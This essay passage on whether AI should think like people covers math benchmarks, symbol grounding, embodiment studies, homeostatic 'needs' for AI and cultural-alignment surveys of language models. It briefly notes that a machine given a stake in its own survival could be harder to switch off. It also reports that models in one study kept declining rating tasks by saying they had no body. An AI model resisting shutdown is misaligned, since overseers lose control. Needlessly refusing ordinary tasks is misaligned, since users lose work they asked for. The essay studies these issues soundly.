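### Research mathematics without a theory of mathematicians

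Recent results in mathematics show how far AI can get without such a theory. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a set of school problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Researchers now use much harder tests, such as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a set of 43 research-level problems. Even a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a Tier 4 score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now claims 98% for the model of that name.

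The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected or removed many faulty problems in June. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI checked whether this access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the access did not help, and it concerns an older model.

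Even with these reservations, the improvement is very large, and it happened without psychologists first explaining how mathematicians find proofs. Mint attributes it partly to the nature of the subject. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. The need for such a standard also limits where the bitter lesson applies. Sutton insists that a learner needs a goal, because without one nothing counts as better or worse. Kidney allocation has no agreed standard, and more computation doesn't provide one.

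The models learned from human proofs and may well have absorbed human techniques, so the results don't show that they think about mathematics in an unhuman way. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a mathematician does. FrontierMath requires an answer that a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead requires proofs or disproofs of 68 open conjectures, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

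Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an unreleased model has since solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried, with code that guarantees the logic of 127 of the solutions. After OpenAI announced an earlier result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. A proof that nobody can follow settles whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians usually also want to know why it is true, which requires reasoning that people can use.

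### Habits that come from human limits

The bitter lesson doesn't explain why human methods should scale badly. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) offers an explanation by tracing much of human thought to three limits. People must learn everything they know from less than a million hours of experience, they each have one brain with fixed computing power, and they can't copy the contents of one brain into another. In his account, people learn fast because their lives are short, break problems into parts because their computing power is limited, and use teaching and language because communication between brains is slow.

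Machines can largely escape all three limits. Developers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on over 400 billion tokens of text. Griffiths calculates that a person talking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. Developers can also copy what one machine has learned directly into another. There may be no point in giving a machine a human habit that exists only to cope with a limit the machine doesn't have.

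Griffiths illustrates the habit of setting subgoals with the Rubik's cube, which can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves, and they work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first. Without subgoals, a solver that tried every possible sequence would have to consider 18 options at each move, because any of the six faces can make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn.

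All sequences of 20 moves: 18²⁰ ≈ 10²⁵

Ten stages of 5 moves, each ending in a subgoal: 10 × 18⁵ ≈ 19 million

The subgoals add 30 moves to the solution and remove almost all of the search. People save even more by memorising a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences of moves, and the whole method fits in a booklet. Griffiths describes this kind of trade with an idea called rational metareasoning, in which a thinker chooses how to think by weighing results against effort:

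value of a way of thinking = expected payoff of the action it leads to − cost of the thinking

It makes sense for a person to solve a Rubik's Cube with 30 extra moves, because finding the 20-move solution takes far more effort than making those moves. Griffiths says that the shortest solutions sit in a gigantic lookup table. A machine with that table can find them with almost no computation, and the human method would only slow it down. He gives a similar explanation for why some of a Go program's moves seemed alien to experts. The program chose those moves for a small expected advantage many turns later, without any subgoal, so the experts could not see what the moves were for.

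The contrast is less sharp than the cube example makes it look, because machines have limits too. No computer can search Go to the end of every possible game, so Go programs need a value function. Sutton explained to Patel that when a chess program learning with such a function takes an opponent's piece, its estimate of its chance of winning goes up, and this increase immediately reinforces the move. The program is rewarded for progress long before the game ends, which partly resembles how subgoals help people.

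Griffiths reaches the same conclusion, arguing that we might want machines to have human traits when they face human constraints. Data is scarce in cosmology and particle physics. A new user may abandon an app that takes too long to learn her preferences. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth faces all three limits at once. A system meant to allocate kidneys as the physician would is also constrained, because she can make only so many choices for it to learn from. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that turned unfamiliar games into short logical rules, which suggests that machines also develop compact ways of thinking without anyone designing them in.

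### Mistakes that people don't share

People may also want a machine to differ from them so that it can catch their mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each read 1,000 scans for tumours, and each is wrong on 10% of them. When they disagree, a specialist takes a careful second look and gets the answer right. When they agree, nobody checks. The errors that slip through are therefore the scans on which both are wrong, and their share is

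P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is each reader's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both readers are wrong on exactly the same scans.

| Correlation (r) | Errors that slip through | Scans sent for a second look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

A perfect copy of the radiologist is useless as a check because it lets through all 100 of her errors. An equally accurate system whose errors are independent of hers lets through 10. Independence can be worth more than accuracy. A system that is wrong on 20% of scans, independently of her, lets through 20 errors (0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000), fewer than a system as accurate as she is whose errors correlate with hers at 0.5. However, it requires 260 second looks instead of 90.

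However, an AI system that works differently from people won't necessarily make errors independent of theirs. A blurred scan is hard for both radiologists and AI systems to read, and a system that learns from radiologists' past diagnoses will learn some of their mistakes, regardless of how it works. Designers have to measure how correlated the errors are, because they can't infer this from the system's method.

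The calculation also assumes that someone can settle every disagreement. In practice, that may be the radiologist herself, who has to decide 180 times whether to believe a system that contradicts her. If she always overrules it or always defers to it, one of the two readings is wasted. Familiar reasoning helps her decide because she can check an argument that she can follow. A system that works differently from people might still give her evidence to check, for example by finding a tumour with a method no person uses and then pointing to a shadow on the scan. Experiments are needed to show how well real teams of people and AI systems handle such disagreements.

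### The Turing trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, makes an economic case against building machines to imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to count a machine as intelligent if its answers were indistinguishable from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, businesses and governments have focused too much on this goal. In a summary quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), he argues that as machines become better substitutes for human labour, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. When machines instead extend what people can do, he argues, workers can still insist on a share of the value created. He also expects such machines to create more value in total, because they make new products and services possible.

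He expects human-like AI to bring higher productivity, more leisure and a better understanding of the human mind, but he thinks the incentives currently favour automation too strongly.

The difficulty for this argument is that a machine doesn't have to think like a person to take a person's job. An employer who replaces a bookkeeper with software cares whether the accounts are right and has no reason to care how the software does the arithmetic. Turing's test also concerns answers, so the trap comes from matching people's output rather than the way they think. A system that works very differently from people can replace workers just as thoroughly, and more so if it outperforms them. Conversely, a system that reasons like a physician might strengthen her position if she uses it for routine cases and keeps the final say.

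## The case that thinking depends on a body

Supporters of embodiment doubt that the right program or training is enough for a computer to think, because they hold that thinking also depends on a body. Researchers who want machines to reason as people do mostly believe it is enough, and so do those who want machines to work differently. People learn what "hot" means partly by touching hot things, whereas a language model learns it from other words. If the embodiment view is right, neither more text nor a better theory of reasoning will give a machine everything people mean by understanding.

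### The dictionary problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave this doubt its best-known form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every character the learner looks up is defined by other characters, so the learner never reaches anything that isn't a character.

Harnad thought the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, were in this position. A program could store the sentence "zebras have stripes" and draw conclusions from it, but only the people using the program knew what a zebra was. Grounding is the connection of words and symbols to perception, action or the things they stand for. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how a machine's symbols could have such a connection without relying on people to interpret them.

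Harnad's answer was to build meaning from the bottom up by tying some symbols to sensory input. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a paper about ChatGPT, he distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. In direct grounding, a learner interacts with things and gets corrective feedback until it can tell their categories apart. In indirect grounding, it learns a new word through words it already understands. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "a horse with stripes".

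*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument targeted only programs that manipulate symbols. A language model works with lists of numbers instead, but much the same question arises when those numbers come only from text.

The philosopher John Searle had made a broader objection in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room, following instructions for answering notes in Chinese. The answers are correct, but the person understands none of them. On this view, adding cameras and microphones wouldn't help, because the person would receive their signals as more meaningless characters. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) uses the phrase "just more Chinese" for such signals. Harnad's remedy therefore works only if a link to the senses does more than deliver extra symbols, and supporters of embodiment disagree about what else a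 body provides.

### Three claims about the body

The weakest claim is that bodily experience shapes concepts. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, for example, holds that people understand a word partly by reactivating traces of what they saw, felt and did when they encountered the thing it names. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) contrasts such theories with the older idea that concepts are abstract symbols detached from the senses. It also notes that concepts can be grounded in regularities of the environment, such as the constant downward pull of gravity, as well as in the body.

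Brain research provides some support for this claim. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* that words such as "grasp" and "run" engage brain circuits involved in those actions. If the claim is right, an AI system with human-like concepts needs the information that bodies provide, but it may not need a body, because that information might come from photographs, sensor recordings or people's descriptions.

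A stronger claim is that understanding requires sensing and acting. Harnad still holds this view, and *Language writ large* describes language models as completely lacking the sensorimotor grounding that connects people's words to the world. A designer who accepted the claim would have to build something like a robot that learned to tell mushrooms from toadstools by picking them and finding out which were safe, because learning from photographs would not be enough.

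Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) defend a related position with a thought experiment in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages. It may learn to imitate their messages, but it has never seen anything they talk about. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) summarise the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* as the claim that no amount of text can connect the words of a system like this to the world.

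The strongest claim comes from the enactive view in philosophy, which holds that a mind requires a living body that must sustain itself. The view grew out of *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and Thompson is a leading defender. On this view, things have meaning for an organism because it can die. Sugar is food to a bacterium only because the bacterium must eat to survive. A robot arm that sorts sugar cubes has no comparable stake in sugar, however good its sensors are. To meet this requirement, engineers would have to build a machine that maintained itself and could fail to do so, which is a very different project from improving a language model.

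*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) starts from a similar objection, that none of the ways researchers have proposed to ground a machine's symbols seems to explain how a symbol could be about something for the machine itself.

Experiments can test the weakest claim fairly directly, but they bear on the second only if its defenders say what a system without a body cannot do. The enactive claim is even harder to test because it is about what a mind is.

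### What text teaches about the senses

The most systematic test of the weakest claim is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The researchers asked four language models to rate about 4,400 English words that people had already rated for two earlier datasets, each word on up to 18 scales. Seven scales measured properties not tied to a specific sense or action, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience what a word refers to through a given sense, including the sense of the body's interior. Five measured how much people experience it by moving a given part of the body, such as the hand or the torso.

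The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. The main change was to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body and so could not experience anything.

People also disagree with each other about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

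| Scales | GPT-4 | The other three models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 20 |

Agreement falls from the first row to the last, as the weakest claim predicts. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because people write less about movement than about sights and sounds, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Both could be true. Every success in the last two rows came from GPT-4, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

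The researchers also compared how words relate to each other across several scales at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people place pasta closer to noodles because pasta and noodles look and taste alike. This tests representational alignment, though it uses the models' stated ratings rather than their internal activity. Again, the models were closest to people on the scales that didn't concern the senses or movement. OpenAI's models were only slightly less human-like on the senses but much less human-like on movement, while Google's were much less human-like on both.

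Two of the models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, had learned from images as well as text. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with its text-only predecessor PaLM, and found that the gains were larger on scales more closely related to sight. Ease of imagining something, for example, is closely related to sight, whereas taste is almost unrelated to it. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and about 26% in Gemini's.

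The study doesn't establish that training on images made the models' concepts more human. There were only 18 scales, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways besides its images. The researchers acknowledge that the companies have not published enough about training to separate the causes. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed comparably to GPT-4, so a model can get such results without images.

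The main tests used models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how today's systems would score. There may also be an easier remedy than giving a model a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a portion of people's sensory and movement ratings substantially improved models' performance. The models improved without having bodies, although the ratings came from people who do. That fits the weakest claim and counts against reading Xu and colleagues' results as support for the second.

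### Seeing movement and moving

In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognize human movement, an ability that seems more closely tied to having a body. A point-light display shows a moving person as a few dots at the main joints, with no outline, clothing or background. People can see at once that the dots are someone dancing or climbing a ladder. The researchers made 228 such clips and asked multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, to choose the correct description from three options.

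The six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 37.6% on clips of one person and 35.1% on clips of two people interacting. Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, and humans scored about 93%. In a related test, *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 models to produce such displays, and more than 90% failed to make even a basic human figure.

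The difference between people and models in Kadambi and colleagues' test is large, but its cause is unclear. The human figure comes from only two people. Each model received eight small, consecutive frames from the middle of a clip, or about a third of a second at ordinary video speed. That may not be enough to tell a chicken dance from a jumping jack, and Kadambi and colleagues say the reduced frames may leave out information the models need.

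They suspect that people do well partly because they have experience moving their own bodies. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* likewise attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also says that newborns can recognise a point-light figure. Newborns may have learned something from moving in the womb, or evolution may have equipped them to notice living things, but their ability doesn't fit easily with the idea that the skill comes from years of action.

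Later models have also improved without acquiring bodies. An early version of Gemini 2.0 described a static point-light figure as a constellation, while later versions recognised a person. The improvement was fragile, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees.

Robots offer a more direct test because they sense and act. A 2025 system called ELLMER connected GPT-4 to a robot arm with a camera and force sensors, and it could make coffee and draw on plates. Kadambi and colleagues note that it still relied on a prepared knowledge base and human-programmed control routines. GPT-4 had also been trained before it was connected to the arm. ELLMER therefore shows that knowledge gained without a body can guide a body, which counts against the view that such knowledge is empty. But the force sensors measured how hard the arm was pressing at each moment, which text could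 not supply.

Other tests show a similar gap between working out what to do and doing it. On EmbodiedBench, a set of 1,128 tasks in simulated environments, models did well at high-level tasks and poorly at low-level ones, and the best, GPT-4o, averaged only 28.9%. On EmbodiedEval, which includes navigation and handling objects, the best model succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 97% for people. Specialised training can help. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google DeepMind adapted for reasoning about physical space, succeeded twice as often as ordinary Gemini 2.0 on robot tasks it had not been trained on.

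These results support giving an AI system sensors and practice if its job is to act in the physical world. None of the robot experiments was designed to settle whether a system that only answers questions needs them.

### How far language can replace the senses

One reply to the embodiment argument is that language already contains much of the information the senses would provide. People describe how things look and feel and what they are used for, and a model can recover much of this from patterns in their words. GPT-3, for example, learned from text alone to make human-like judgements of musical pitch.

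People born blind provide the best human evidence for this reply. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind or partially sighted represented colours, and responded to colour words, much as sighted people did. They could learn from conversation how red and orange are related without having seen either, so sight isn't necessary for a well-organised concept of colour.

The evidence is weaker against the second and third claims. People born blind still move, touch things and feel heat. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and internal sensation are related to visual knowledge, so blind people may learn some of what sight would have taught them through their other senses. A language model trained only on text has no other senses to learn from. It also needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which suggests that language is at best an inefficient substitute for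 experience.

Another reply treats grounding as a matter of degree. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, say that people acquire concepts from both the senses and language, and that language models can help separate the two contributions. Ellie Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that the role of grounding in human meaning is unsettled, so a lack of grounding doesn't automatically disqualify a model. She proposes comparing the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems. If the concepts don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question being studied. If they do, data from people can show which system is the better model of the mind.

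Guilbeault and colleagues turn this into a prediction. If training on more kinds of data is enough, models should improve in areas that language describes poorly when developers add suitable data. Otherwise, those areas should remain difficult. Smell is one such area, and they report that models predict smell better when given information about the chemical composition of molecules, without having to smell anything. Results for colour so far suggest the opposite, because the similarities between colours in vision models still differ systematically from those that people see.

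This is a good way to decide what a system should learn from. But Searle argued that a system could give all the right answers without understanding them. Someone who agrees with him, or with the enactive view, will not accept test performance as proof of understanding.

### Giving machines something to lose

Some researchers want to give machines needs as well as cameras and limbs. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that would regulate their own condition as living things do, through homeostasis, which keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. They suggested using soft materials fitted with sensors so that the robots could detect damage to themselves. They hoped such robots would have a source of motivation and something equivalent to feelings, and would cope better with unfamiliar surroundings.

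Kadambi, Damasio and colleagues extend the idea to AI systems like ChatGPT in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*. They distinguish external embodiment (interaction with the world) from internal embodiment (a lasting record of the system's own state), and argue that AI research has concentrated on the first and neglected the second.

A simple version of a need can be written as a rule for rewarding a learning program:

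discomfort = (target level − present level)²

reward = discomfort before acting − discomfort after acting

Suppose the target for energy is 100 and the program is at 60. Eating 30 units takes it to 90, which lowers its discomfort from 1,600 to 100 and earns it a reward of 1,500. Eating another 30 takes it to 120, which raises its discomfort to 400 and loses it 300. The program therefore has a reason to stop eating, unlike a program that earns a point for every item of food.

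UCLA Health describes a looser version for language models, in which internal signals would track things like uncertainty and processing load. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, says that without internal penalties a system has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation. Some of the team work at USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, which says the team also expects such mechanisms to favour empathetic responses. The team sees these mechanisms as a safety measure, although a machine that cares about its own survival could also be harder to switch off.

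Researchers have tested parts of the proposal, but only in simpler systems. Some have built artificial agents that regulate an internal state. Kadambi and colleagues also cite experiments in which networks became more efficient and performed better when they learned to predict their own internal activity while learning to classify things. In the experiment most relevant to empathy, learning agents with homeostatic needs helped each other only when the researchers linked their internal states.

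The energy example shows why the link matters. If an agent at 90 gives 20 units to a partner at 50, its own discomfort rises from 100 to 900, so an agent that counts only its own state will keep the food. The gift also lowers the partner's discomfort from 2,500 to 900, which outweighs the giver's increase, so an agent that counts both states equally will share. Needs alone gave the agents no reason to share, so the researchers had to make each agent's comfort depend on the other's.

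Kadambi and colleagues say that nobody has yet given a multimodal language model internal embodiment in the biological sense, and they propose tests to use once someone does. One would test whether a system keeps its simulated energy and temperature stable, even when resting or looking for food interferes with its assigned task. Another would test whether it shares resources with an agent in distress.

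A system might pass these tests without satisfying the enactive view. When a simulated agent's energy reaches zero, nothing happens to the computer, and the programmer can reset the number. A soft robot comes closer because it can tear, but it doesn't grow or repair its own body as an organism does. Describing the more modest signals in bodily terms may be unnecessary. A weather forecast can include its uncertainty, and a language model could learn to report its own without anything resembling hunger.

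## The case that AI must fit many cultures

People grow up in societies with different ideas of fairness, politeness, family and sound argument. An AI system built to resemble people therefore has to resemble some people more than others. Researchers who study culture object that psychologists have mostly studied one unusual group and treated the findings as true of all people.

### Whose minds psychologists studied

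The usual form of this objection comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010). The paper criticised behavioural scientists for routinely making broad claims about human psychology after studying only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) separates two claims in the paper. The first is that the evidence is narrow because far too many of the subjects are American university students. The second, more controversial claim is that WEIRD people tend to be outliers on traits that vary between societies, including visual perception, cooperation and the sense of fairness. If only the first claim is true, a designer who copies psychology's findings is using results that may or may not hold elsewhere. If the second is also true, the designer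 is copying an unusual group.

Good evidence supports the first claim. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* cites an analysis in which over 70% of the samples in a leading journal, *Psychological Science*, came from WEIRD populations. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* finds that psychological research now comes from a wider range of countries, mostly because of China, but that Africa and Latin America still contribute very little.

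The second claim is harder to establish because people in different places may not see an experiment in the same way. In a typical economic game, a researcher gives one player some money and asks how much of it to offer a stranger. Offers vary between societies, and Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that this may be because players interpret the situation differently. Players in one society might treat the money as a windfall to share, for example, while players in another treat it as a wage. Both groups could then reason about fairness in the same way and still make different offers. An AI system could be a process match for both groups, but it would give the wrong answer whenever it misread the situation.

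### Placing models and countries on one map

Researchers who want to know which people a language model resembles often give it a survey that people have already answered. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave one to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. OpenAI has since replaced those models, but the study still shows how the method works.

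Tao and colleagues started from a map of the world's values by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It rests on ten survey questions about matters such as happiness, trust, respect for authority, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. Each person's answers give a position on two axes:

position on an axis = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

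Here z is how far an answer is from the average answer, in standard deviations, and w is that question's weight. A statistical procedure picks the weights so that two axes capture as much of the variation in people's answers as possible. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and protection of the environment. The other runs from traditional values to secular ones. A country's position is the average for the people surveyed there. The researchers had complete data for 107 countries and territories.

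They then asked each model the same ten questions, telling it to answer as "an average human being". To reduce the influence of wording, they repeated the questions with nine variants of that phrase, such as "a typical person", and averaged the results, except for GPT-3, which got only one version. All five models' answers were close to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

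Next, they told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, a method called cultural prompting. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were from people's actual answers before and after cultural prompting.

| Country or territory | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
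| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of people there in 71% of cases. The average distance that remained was about as large as the distance between Uruguayans' answers and GPT-4o's when no country was named. For Finland, naming the country moved GPT-4o's answers further from people's.

The map also leaves out most of the variation in people's answers, because its two axes capture only 39% of it. A model can therefore sit next to Finland and still differ from Finns in many ways. Plotting Finland as a single point hides the differences among Finns too. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, a 2025 comparison covering 20 countries, found that the models' answers for all of them bunched near the middle of almost every scale. A model that always gives middling answers will appear to fit any country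 whose average is middling, whatever it has learned about that country.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

Tao and colleagues asked all their questions in English. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) tested whether the language of the questions makes a difference. The researchers gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a set of psychological measures in both Chinese and English. They ran each measure 100 times per language and reset the model between runs (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*).

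Some measures concerned social orientation, or how much someone puts the group before the self. For instance, the models rated statements about loyalty to a group, and chose between pairs of circles that overlapped more or less to show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. Other measures concerned cognitive style, which cultural psychologists call analytic when it focuses on separate objects and formal rules, and holistic when it focuses on context and relationships. One test used an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises but is plainly false: everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy.

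When answering in Chinese rather than English, both models picked circles with more overlap, attributed more of people's behaviour to their situation and were more likely to reject the argument about cigarettes. They also rated it more likely that two kindergarteners who fight would become lovers as adults, which the researchers count as holistic because it means expecting change.

The difference also appeared in advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT helped an insurance company choose a slogan. It leaned towards a slogan about the customer's family when asked in Chinese, and one about the customer's own peace of mind when asked in English. Telling the model in English to answer as an average person from China moved its answers towards those it gave in Chinese.

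Asking a model the same question a hundred times shows how consistently it answers that question, but not how it would answer others. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) point out that each task had only 4 to 12 items. Lu and colleagues had not released those items, so Sun and Wang wrote their own, 30 to 60 for each of four experiments, and tested eight newer models on them. They found no overall effect of language in any experiment, though a few models shifted on particular tasks, and ERNIE still chose different circles in the two languages.

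Sun and Wang used different models and different questions, and at the same time made the models give reasons, which may itself alter the answers. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined their reply on the grounds that it did not fundamentally challenge the conclusions. The two papers are compatible if the effect was real in two older models but isn't general. Lu and colleagues advised caution about extending their findings to other models, and said they did not mean that AI has a culture in the way people do.

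Later results are mixed in the same way. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), Chinese prompts produced slightly more collective explanations of behaviour, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, English prompts produced more detailed descriptions of scenes than Chinese prompts did.

Naming a country in a prompt seems to affect the values in AI-generated pictures more than switching the prompt's language does. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) scored the values expressed in pictures from six image generators. Mentioning China in an English prompt raised the score for power distance, meaning acceptance of hierarchy, by an average of 0.31. Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English changed no score by more than 0.09. When a prompt named no country, the pictures were generally closer to the American ones.

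### How far the question makes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that surveys of this kind measure anything stable in a model. Their clearest test concerns a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who repeatedly made GPT-4o choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. They concluded that the model valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones.

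Khan and colleagues suspected that this ranking depended on forcing a choice. For every pair of 11 countries, in both orders, they asked GPT-4o whether it would save a person from country A or a person from country B. In one version, it answered on a four-point scale, from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B. The other version added a fifth option in the middle, "No preference". They converted the answers to scores between 0 and 1 and averaged them for each country.

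On the four-point scale, the model favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. A researcher who used only one scale would have reported that the model was either biased or perfectly fair, depending on the scale.

The test doesn't prove that the ranking was meaningless. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option would have cancelled out. Something about the countries probably influenced the model when it had to choose, and a system that allocates scarce aid would also have to choose. But the four-point scale can't distinguish a slight preference that breaks a tie from a belief that some lives are worth more.

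Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, but reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These small changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

They also tested cultural prompting on 180 of these questions. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from each other. With prompts optimised by a program, they were still nearly twice as far. So people in Nigeria would usually be a better guide to opinion in Jordan than a model told to answer as a Jordanian. This can be true even though GPT-4o came so close to Jordan on Tao and colleagues' map, because errors on separate questions can cancel out when a formula reduces ten answers to two coordinates.

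Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. Tao and colleagues found that five OpenAI models resembled north-western Europeans by default, and in four of them the result held across ten wordings. The finding still stands for ten questions in one format, but they did not vary the order of the options or the scale. There is also reasonable evidence that naming a country changes a model's answers, but not that it reliably makes them accurate.

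The claim that a model has a culture, meaning a settled outlook that shows in all its answers, has not held up. Researchers also cannot safely infer a model's outlook from one or two cultural dimensions. When Khan and colleagues tried this, the inference barely beat chance for the models and did no better on survey data from real countries.

### Culture as something people do

Critics who draw on anthropology think the problem starts with how researchers define culture, before they write a questionnaire. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to treating culture as a list of values and facts that a model can get right or wrong. They say that people continually enact culture as they deal with each other, so what an action means depends on who does it, to whom and when.

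Their model is "thick description", a method that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, and only someone who knows the situation can tell them apart. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) recalls Geertz's best-known case, the Balinese cockfight, where a man would sometimes stake a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a visibly weaker bird. Geertz explained that these bets were about loyalty and saving face. An observer who looked only at the money would call the man irrational, and a system that learned values from the men's choices alone would learn the wrong ones.

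Orlowski and colleagues set three conditions for an AI system to fit a culture. Suppose a junior employee in Jakarta asks an assistant to help her decline an invitation to a wedding in her manager's family. First, the assistant needs a good representation of a limited setting, such as office life in Jakarta, because nobody can represent a whole culture. Second, it must be able to write a message that conveys the right degree of respect, which takes more than facts about Indonesian weddings. Third, it must respond to what she has told it, such as whether she and the manager are close. A message that suits her might offend someone else's manager, so they conclude that cultural fit is a property of particular conversations, not of a model.

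They would therefore judge systems by watching people use them in real situations and asking users from different backgrounds what they thought of the answers, then revise the systems in response. Schmer-Galunder would go further, giving the communities that a system affects the authority to say what their practices mean and protecting some parts of life from optimisation altogether.

These proposals rest on the idea that an answer taken out of its setting reveals little, which Khan and colleagues' tests also suggest. They are much less useful to a developer who must decide this month which of two models to release. Anthropological fieldwork takes one to three years, and Schmer-Galunder concedes that it is impractical here. It is also unclear who speaks for a community. She acknowledges that anthropologists developed many of their concepts in the service of colonial administrations, which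 often chose a community's representatives to suit themselves. A modest version seems workable, with developers keeping their surveys as a rough check and sending people to observe a few important uses closely.

### Models as cultural technologies

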